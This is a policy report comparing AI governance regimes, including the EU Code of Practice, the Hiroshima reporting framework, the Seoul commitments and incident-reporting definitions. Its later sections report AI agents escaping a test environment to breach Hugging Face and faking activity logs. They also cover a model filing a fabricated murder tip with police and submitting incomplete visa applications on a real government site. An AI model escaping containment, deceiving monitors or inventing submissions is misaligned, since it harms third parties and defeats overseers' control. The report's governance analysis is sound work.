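The EU has linked a voluntary text more closely to a binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test their models and reduce serious risks. The Act describes these duties only briefly, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. For example, it lists risks developers should examine, such as major accidents and loss of control over a model. Industry, academics and civil society groups sent almost 430 submissions during drafting, according to ITU.

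Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a more predictable way to show the European Commission that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and run its own tests, and the Act provides for fines.

But signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies. Schwab and colleagues point out that under the Act only a harmonised standard can do that. A harmonised standard is a technical standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The most detailed rules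 for frontier models in the study therefore bind only the companies that signed them.

Researchers disagree about whether the code will affect models sold outside Europe. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different model for each market would cost too much. The first argument is more convincing for paperwork, and the second for testing and safeguards.

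### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues studied governments that have to regulate models built elsewhere. Their sample was the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They included a jurisdiction only if, on published estimates, no developer based there had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. France and Canada qualified because Mistral and Cohere were below that threshold.

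Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each document's legal force separately from the wording of its provisions, since guidance can use the word "must" without creating a legal duty. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. An AI model helped with about 80% of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

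Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions, Brazil 18 and the United Kingdom 12. The UK provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. The paper counts ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own but names only nine. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding rules apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions belong to the Friends group of the G7's Hiroshima process, so endorsing an international text is more common than legislating on it.

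The researchers found 136 provisions on model evaluation, only six of them in binding law. They write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty on developers, but in the main text they also count Article 30 of South Korea's act. Under that article, companies should try to have high-impact AI certified in advance, which is at most a weak duty.

Ninety of the 136 provisions involve companies or agencies assessing themselves, and 30 require or allow an independent evaluator. Governments have largely borrowed independent evaluation from financial supervision and data protection. The UAE's central bank, for example, expects outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year, as it might for any important supplier. In Dubai's financial free zone, the data protection commissioner uses an existing power to accredit the bodies that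 certify AI systems.

Another 23 provisions create safety institutes, test tools and similar facilities without requiring anyone to be evaluated. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has skilled staff and tests frontier models, but developers choose which models to submit and the institute can't order them to change anything. Building expertise before imposing duties is sensible, since a regulator that doesn't understand the tests can't judge the results. But these provisions could also let a government look active for years while developers face no new requirements.

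Some guidance has more force than its legal form suggests. A bank that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI may risk its licence. An expert the researchers interviewed said that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study can't show how common this is, because it covers what documents require, not what companies do. In the FATF's terms, it measures technical compliance. The EU's good coverage is partly a result of the method, since the researchers based their categories on the AI Act as well as on OECD and G7 texts.

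### Grades from S to D

The other comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), covers 24 countries, including the United States and China, and uses public evidence up to 31 August 2026. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet summit. A researcher from Beijing and one from Cambridge led the project, and Chinese technology companies contributed to it.

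The team answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI strategy. They used the answers to grade the country from S (the best) to D on each of 22 indicators, but gave no overall score or rank. They take an S or an A to mean "relatively stable arrangements". Countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of grades were S or A, and worst on accountability, with 27%.

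A country can score fairly well on the indicator for laws and policies with very little law. A bill that the government has sent to parliament is enough for a B, as is a law in force that imposes no obligations. The country gets an A if a regulator has also held one meeting with a company about a specific AI product since the start of 2024. An S requires much more, including binding rules for general-purpose or similar models and a decision against a specific product.

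Sixteen of the 24 countries got an S or an A for setting standards. A country can get an A by copying an international standard, taking part in the ISO and IEC committee and publishing a plan, even if no company uses the standard. Only five countries got an S or an A for controlling deployment, where an A requires the authorities to have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. Part of the difference therefore comes from the grading rules. The deployment rule is flawed because a country where no system needed such action can't get an A.

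The grades also combine whether a country has laws with whether it applies them, as the FATF's did before 2013. On the laws indicator, a B can mean that a country has only a bill, or that it has strict rules but hasn't yet investigated anyone. The yes-or-no answers are more informative because they record the two separately. But they depend on what a government publishes, since the team answered "no" whenever it found no evidence.

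### Japan, South Korea and the EU

Japan relies heavily on international texts but gives them little legal force. It led the G7's Hiroshima process in 2023 and used the results in its guidelines for business. Its 2025 AI law directs the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with international norms, but has no penalties for developers. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in binding law. The firmest requirements apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. They are in a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which calls for checks before release and again after a major update.

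South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, defines AI much as the OECD does. Its rules for the most capable models apply only to a model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a severe impact. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

The EU also used the OECD's definition of AI, and under the AI Act, codes of practice should take "international approaches" into account. But the EU wrote its own rules for general-purpose models and set a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, though the developer can contest this.

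In the EU, the developer of a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations would have to test it for systemic risks, unless the Commission accepted that the model posed none. South Korea's rules for the most capable models would not cover it. Japan has no computing threshold, so the developer would face compulsory checks mainly if it wanted a government contract.

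## What AI developers report under voluntary frameworks, and who checks it

In most countries, no law requires AI developers to disclose their safety work, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The main international channel for such reports is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments started at their May 2023 summit.

The G7 Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include finding and reducing risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and can't do, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content. Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* compared the code with G7 members' AI rules and found that they fitted together well. This made the code easy to endorse, and 57 countries had joined its Friends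 Group by January 2026. The fit also suggests that the code asked for little that the G7 governments didn't already want.

In March 2024 the G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies applied the code and asked the OECD for help. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

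### What a company sends in

The first version of the framework had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. governance and the handling of incidents
5. showing which content is AI-generated
6. research on safety
7. benefits to society

Each organisation filled in the form itself and could describe a single model or the whole company, at any length. Most questions invited free text, but a few could be answered in a word. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered only "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks.

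The OECD then publishes the answers under the name of the organisation that submitted them, and states in its disclaimer that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Organisations that take part can get recognition under a Hiroshima brand, but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. OECD analysts later summarise the reports as a group. Calling this process "monitoring" overstates it, because nobody visits the company, questions its staff or asks for documents, as FATF assessors do with a government.

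### Reading the answers

Asked when and how it tests in secure environments, OpenAI replied in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025) that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards". It said it used them particularly for unreleased models, tests with sensitive data, and exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its protections included restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring.

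In its 2025 answer, OpenAI said that it had secure environments, roughly when it used them and what kinds of controls they had. It didn't name the standards, give the share of tests that took place there or say whether anyone had tried to break out. Most of the protections it listed are designed to keep unauthorised people out and secrets in, but the agent that hacked Hugging Face fifteen months later started from inside. That doesn't make the answer false, since the question wasn't about containing agents, but nobody could have judged from it how well the environments would contain one.

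The documents that developers cite in their answers don't always give much detail. In response to a question on the form about the sources of its training data, OpenAI referred readers to its system cards, which it publishes with major models, and said it keeps this information general to protect trade secrets. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, published the next day, lists only the public internet, partner companies, and users and human trainers as sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's index of developer openness, gave OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data.

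Anthropic wrote even less on the form. In 33 of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), it did little more than direct readers to other pages, mostly its own Transparency Hub. The hub is detailed, so this avoids repetition, but Anthropic keeps editing it. The hub's *Voluntary commitments* page, for example, now discusses compliance with California's SB 53, which didn't exist when Anthropic filed its report. Readers who follow the references today therefore can't be sure they are seeing what Anthropic reported in April 2025.

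### The first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and its *A milestone in international AI transparency* promised "unprecedented transparency" about how leading developers manage risk. The organisations that filed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD's analysis that September, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 organisations, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year.

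The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the first 19 reports, describes some useful differences between companies. Those that sell to consumers often published documentation on their models, while those that sell to businesses tended to share it privately with clients. Practices on training data were inconsistent, and only a few large technology companies were leading the use of watermarks and similar tools. Other findings are less informative. For example, all participants reported several layers of protection against risk, which doesn't help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one.

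*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of the first round of reporting, published by two Washington research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those who had designed the framework or might use it. The survey drew 110 responses, more from researchers than from any other group. The study usefully included organisations that had not filed reports, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked the companies that had.

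The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Some answered as developers and others as businesses that use AI. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. Many described safety tests, but few gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well their precautions worked.

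The researchers also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, though they could have given the most, and relied on documents they had already published. The researchers partly blamed the form, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. For example, a company could describe its privacy policy in general terms without explaining how it removed personal details from training data.

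The survey is the weakest part of the study. The researchers found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers can't represent the whole AI industry. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail, and awareness is probably lower among people outside those networks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon. If these ties influenced the study, they more likely softened its criticism than sharpened it. Readers can easily check the findings on the reports' length, scope and missing figures, because the reports are public.

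### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on 28 May 2026. It is simpler to fill in, and several questions now pair tick boxes with space for an explanation, so analysts can count how many organisations claim to follow a given practice. It also adds questions about AI agents and distinguishes between model developers, companies that build applications on other firms' models, and companies that only use AI. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had already pledged to report.

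The OECD published 31 reports under the new version on 2 October and four more by 19 November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had filed again. Amazon and SoftBank had not, although both had pledged to, as had the French developer Mistral AI. Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged in May had a new report on the OECD's list by 19 November. The others can still file, and the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

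Two OECD blog posts give early results. The more detailed one, *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can access and the other systems it is connected to. This is worrying if the other 18 don't do so, because an agent's ability to cause harm depends heavily on what it can reach. But some may do it without having described it.

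Wider participation also affects the results. One of the organisations that described its checks on agents has fewer than ten employees, and it counts as much as OpenAI. Cohere is the only one of the 15 newcomers in October known for training large general-purpose models. The others include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Nine of the 15 are French, probably partly because France held the G7 presidency that year.

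Such firms are worth including because they decide which tools and customer records an agent can use, and a frontier developer may know little about those decisions. The new version also gives model developers their own questions, so the smaller firms don't have to displace them. But a statement that most organisations take some precaution will increasingly describe companies that train no models. If the OECD wants to track frontier risk, it will have to report frontier developers' results separately.

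Some frontier developers still do not take part in the framework. Meta and xAI joined neither the first round nor the second. The first version was open only to organisations from countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related group, or that had adopted the OECD's AI Principles. This excluded organisations from China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and from 13 countries in the Hiroshima AI Process's own Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates.

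### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments are aimed more directly at frontier developers. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it couldn't keep below the thresholds.

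Committing to a safety framework is a much stronger promise than filling in a questionnaire, and it is easy to check whether a company has published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds and can rewrite them. The commitments ask companies to explain how outsiders, such as governments or academics, are involved in assessing their risks, but no organisation is responsible for checking whether a company has crossed a threshold.

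SB 53 has since made part of the Seoul promise compulsory for large frontier developers. Anthropic now has a framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, and it also keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which can go further than the law. The law's penalty for breaking a framework probably doesn't apply to promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

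In 2023 the Biden White House also obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, including testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Apple joined in 2024. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a new accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force.

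| Promise | Companies | What they agree to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Eight actions, such as testing models and protecting weights | No official checker |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Publish a safety framework and stop if a model's risks can't be kept below its thresholds | No official checker |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | 25 reports in 2025 and 35 under version 2.0 | Answer questions about their practices | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers unchecked |
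| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | An outside auditor; Trump said he would also name someone to oversee the accord |

Of the four, only the accord includes an outside check. The check's usefulness will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, which standard the auditor applies, and whether the public sees the findings. An auditor who confirms only that a company follows its own procedures can approve a company with weak ones.

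### Outside scores

Academics and campaigners have scored companies themselves because there is no official checker. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

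A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well, because the researchers could only give credit for what was public. Companies also have a sensible reason to keep some security measures secret. Even so, a public promise has little value if nobody outside the company can check it, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Some commitments also didn't fit every company, since the 16 companies ranged from developers of frontier models to firms that mostly build on other companies' models.

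The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which assesses whether companies' practices are good enough for the risks they create. For the Winter 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, four companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek) got a D, and Alibaba got a D-. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

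The panel's evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies, so the index also depends partly on self-reporting. In the questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company could choose "Prefer not to answer" and skip the whole section on whistleblowing. The grades also reflect the experts' views on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks human-level AI is decades away might see little need for a detailed plan to control it. The institute has its own public position on how dangerous AI is, though the outside panel gives some protection against bias.

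OpenAI's 83% and its C+ are compatible because a company can keep a fairly easy promise without being safe. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties. The gap between the best and worst companies is more informative than either scale, since companies that had much the same opportunity to publish scored very differently on both.

### Is self-reporting worth having?

Companies that filed Hiroshima reports say doing so helped them internally. To answer the questions, they had to find out who was responsible for what, and some discovered gaps. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, presents this as a benefit separate from transparency. The claim is plausible, especially for firms that had never written their practices down. But the evidence comes from the participants, and the ministry is part of the government that launched the Hiroshima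 process.

The reports can also spread good practice. A small firm can read a few dozen examples of how others test an AI agent for free. Business customers can use the reports to choose a supplier, and governments could consider them when buying AI systems. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that openness can win customers. Pressure from buyers is the best hope for influencing developers without legal force, since it would work a little like the banks' reaction to the grey list.

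But buyers can exert that pressure only if they can tell good companies from bad ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with better practices gains little if outsiders can't see how it differs, while a company with worse practices has reason to resist any format that would reveal the difference. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to their idea of ranking or scoring the reports. By contrast, banks can read a country's FATF ratings without that country's consent.

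When nobody verifies the reports, organizations can also benefit from writing them well. Some small firms used theirs partly as advertising, and a consultancy can fill one with the advice it gives to clients. Large companies instead have an incentive to be vague, because every precise claim is a risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a lawyer will usually prefer "high security standards" to a named standard that the company might fail to meet. The result may be mock compliance, in which companies appear to follow a framework without doing so in practice.

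It is also hard to tell whether the code led to the practices that companies report. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the companies in the OECD's analysis emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that tests its models because of the AI Act can report the same tests under the Hiroshima framework. To separate the code's effect from that of EU law, researchers would have to compare companies' practices before and after they filed reports, ideally with those of similar companies that never filed. There seems to be no such study.

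On balance, self-reporting is worth having because it takes few resources and gives outsiders a dated statement to hold a company to, provided the company writes its answers on the form and doesn't just link to pages that it later edits. But it is poor evidence that a company is safe. As a modest improvement, Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of a report were independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. This would have added useful detail to OpenAI's 2025 report, in which the company wrote that an independent third party audits its security at least once a year but didn't name the auditor or give any findings in that answer.

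## Which AI incidents must be reported, and to whom

An incident report describes one occasion when something went wrong, unlike a transparency report, which covers a company's general practices. Governments can compare incident reports only if they agree on what counts as an incident. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's real website. Depending on the definition, this counts as 20 incidents, as one, or as none because the department didn't process any of the applications.

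Published counts of AI incidents differ widely. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October 2026. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, counts more than 80 in his own tally. Participants at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, held by the US standards agency NIST, recommended common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

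### The OECD's form

The OECD defines an AI incident by its harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

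An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards therefore include near misses, which could have become incidents but did not.

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turned these definitions into a form with 29 criteria. They started with 88 candidates from four sources, including the OECD's portal on product recalls and the AI Incidents Database, an independent collection of cases. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

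1. a title
2. a description
3. how the AI system is related to the incident, for example as its direct cause
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. severity, from hazard to disaster
7. the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This makes sense because anyone can fill in the form, and a member of the public may not know which model was involved. But two governments could hold complete reports on the same event and be unable to match them. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting governments make more of the criteria mandatory.

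### Five definitions compared

| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident and hazard | Any of the harms above, or a plausible risk of one | None | Any authority that uses the form; the OECD also plans to take reports for its own database | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Binding on developers of models with systemic risk |
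| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; also some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
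| US guidance, October 2026 | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach its operator's controls, and near misses | None | NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Voluntary |

The EU's list of harms is similar to the OECD's, but most harms must be more severe to meet the EU's threshold. Reporting deadlines in the code of practice depend on the type of harm, and signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

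California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The law's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if somebody is hurt or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

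Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the reporting deadlines. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state office that receives the reports. California therefore learns about the general risks of internal use but may not be told when a particular model escapes.

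The US guidance sorts events by what the agent did, not by how much harm followed. NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence", as an executive order now requires, but its definitions don't depend on a system being smarter than people. A control incident differs from an ordinary cyber incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, because the AI system itself is the source of the problem. The event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the visa applications fit this definition well, because nobody hacked the model and the model didn't hack the State Department.

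A control incident involves an "uninstructed" action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't qualify if the operator or an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, that is not primarily a control incident, however bad the result. The distinction helps researchers measure how often agents break rules without being told to, but it is less useful to victims, who suffer the same damage either way.

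The guidance's ten practices range from restricting an agent's internet access to keeping logs that the agent can't alter. Under the guidance, companies should follow any reporting laws that already apply to them and voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. The guidance mostly recommends what the slides call information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments.

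A non-binding federal reporting standard could acquire legal force in California. According to the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the state's emergency office can accept a federal standard in place of its own. A company that then chose to report under the federal standard would have to follow it.

### Hugging Face

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked them to show how well they could hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

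The hack would clearly have been a control incident under the US guidance, had the guidance existed then. It was probably also an incident under the OECD definition, if unauthorised access to a company's systems counts as harm to its property. But at a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

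That is clearly right for the three categories that depend on death, injury or catastrophe, but less certain for the fourth. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. Later in August, the evaluator METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer's monitors. It is debatable whether this also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The official spoke before METR's findings came out. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has opened an investigation into the hack.

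OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The notice doesn't show that the event met the EU's definition, because a company may report as a precaution. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. But the public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face.

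Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that in August OpenAI called for SB 53 to be expanded so that developers would monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover an agent that causes trouble through a form open to everyone, as happened in Philadelphia.

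### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including the department's page for such tips. The message claimed the sender recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

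A false tip could have wasted police time or thrown suspicion on an innocent person, so it fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. Nobody was hurt, and the tip would almost certainly fall below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and the EU.

The case is harder to classify under the US guidance, and two honest companies could reach different answers. One of the guidance's examples of a control incident is an agent that contacts outsiders without permission. But according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, and the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The definition also covers implicit policies, and a sensible operator would expect a model not to invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic could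 still argue that the message wasn't "significant" because a spam filter caught it.

The dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to* show why a reporting rule has to separate when an event happened, when the developer found out and when the affected party was told. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery are from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

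| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| The developer finds out | 20 July | 28 September |
| The affected party finds out | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 7 October, from Anthropic |

Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. In fact 81 days passed, and for 72 of them Anthropic didn't know about the tip. It then took nine days to tell the police. That would have met California's 15-day deadline, had the law applied, but not New York's 72 hours. (In another case, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened.)

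None of the legal deadlines covers those 72 days, because they all start when the developer learns of the incident. That is fair to companies, which can't report what they don't know about, but a company that monitors its agents carelessly will find fewer incidents and have less to report. A deadline therefore works properly only alongside a duty to monitor. The date of discovery can also be disputed. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, but has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

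The White House responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the fake police tip and other incidents. Officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The following week, the government's new Super Intelligence Force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for such reports. The United States has no comprehensive AI law, so the penalty for ignoring the demand is unclear.

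### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that existing rules don't reliably bring incidents to light or ensure that other developers learn from them. Its brief, written by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
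4. require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry

The first two would have made the biggest difference in July. Both the Hugging Face breach and the Philadelphia tip came from models that were being tested, and the tip did no known harm.

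The published investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good argument for the third. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done, but only over 18 days ending on 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report was valuable, but a company that chooses what investigators examine can keep them from examining its own management. OpenAI had also notified the EU, but the EU doesn't require an independent investigation.

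Tracing matters because the people affected often can't tell who or what caused an incident. The Philadelphia tip appeared to come from a witness, and Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI had linked the breach to its own tests. Preserving data matters because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. METR's findings showed that logs an agent can edit aren't enough.

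Near misses are the hardest part to put into law. According to National Law Review's summary, the US guidance defines a near miss as any event that stopped short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable. An agent under test may try thousands of blocked actions in a day, and a cautious lawyer could treat many of them as near misses. A regulator that received all of them would struggle to find the few that mattered. A narrower rule could start with cases where an agent got past at least one safeguard and only another safeguard, or luck, prevented harm. The Philadelphia tip would qualify because a spam filter stopped it.

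### Candour and lawsuits

The main objection to detailed reports is that they can be used against the company that writes them. A good report explains what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. The worry is realistic, since a non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach within months (OpenAI says the case has no merit). If a report can expose a company to a lawsuit, its lawyers will want to cut everything the law doesn't require.

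California gives incident reports limited protection. The public, including journalists, can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), but the governor and legislators can see them, sometimes with parts redacted. The exemption doesn't guarantee that a report won't be used in court.

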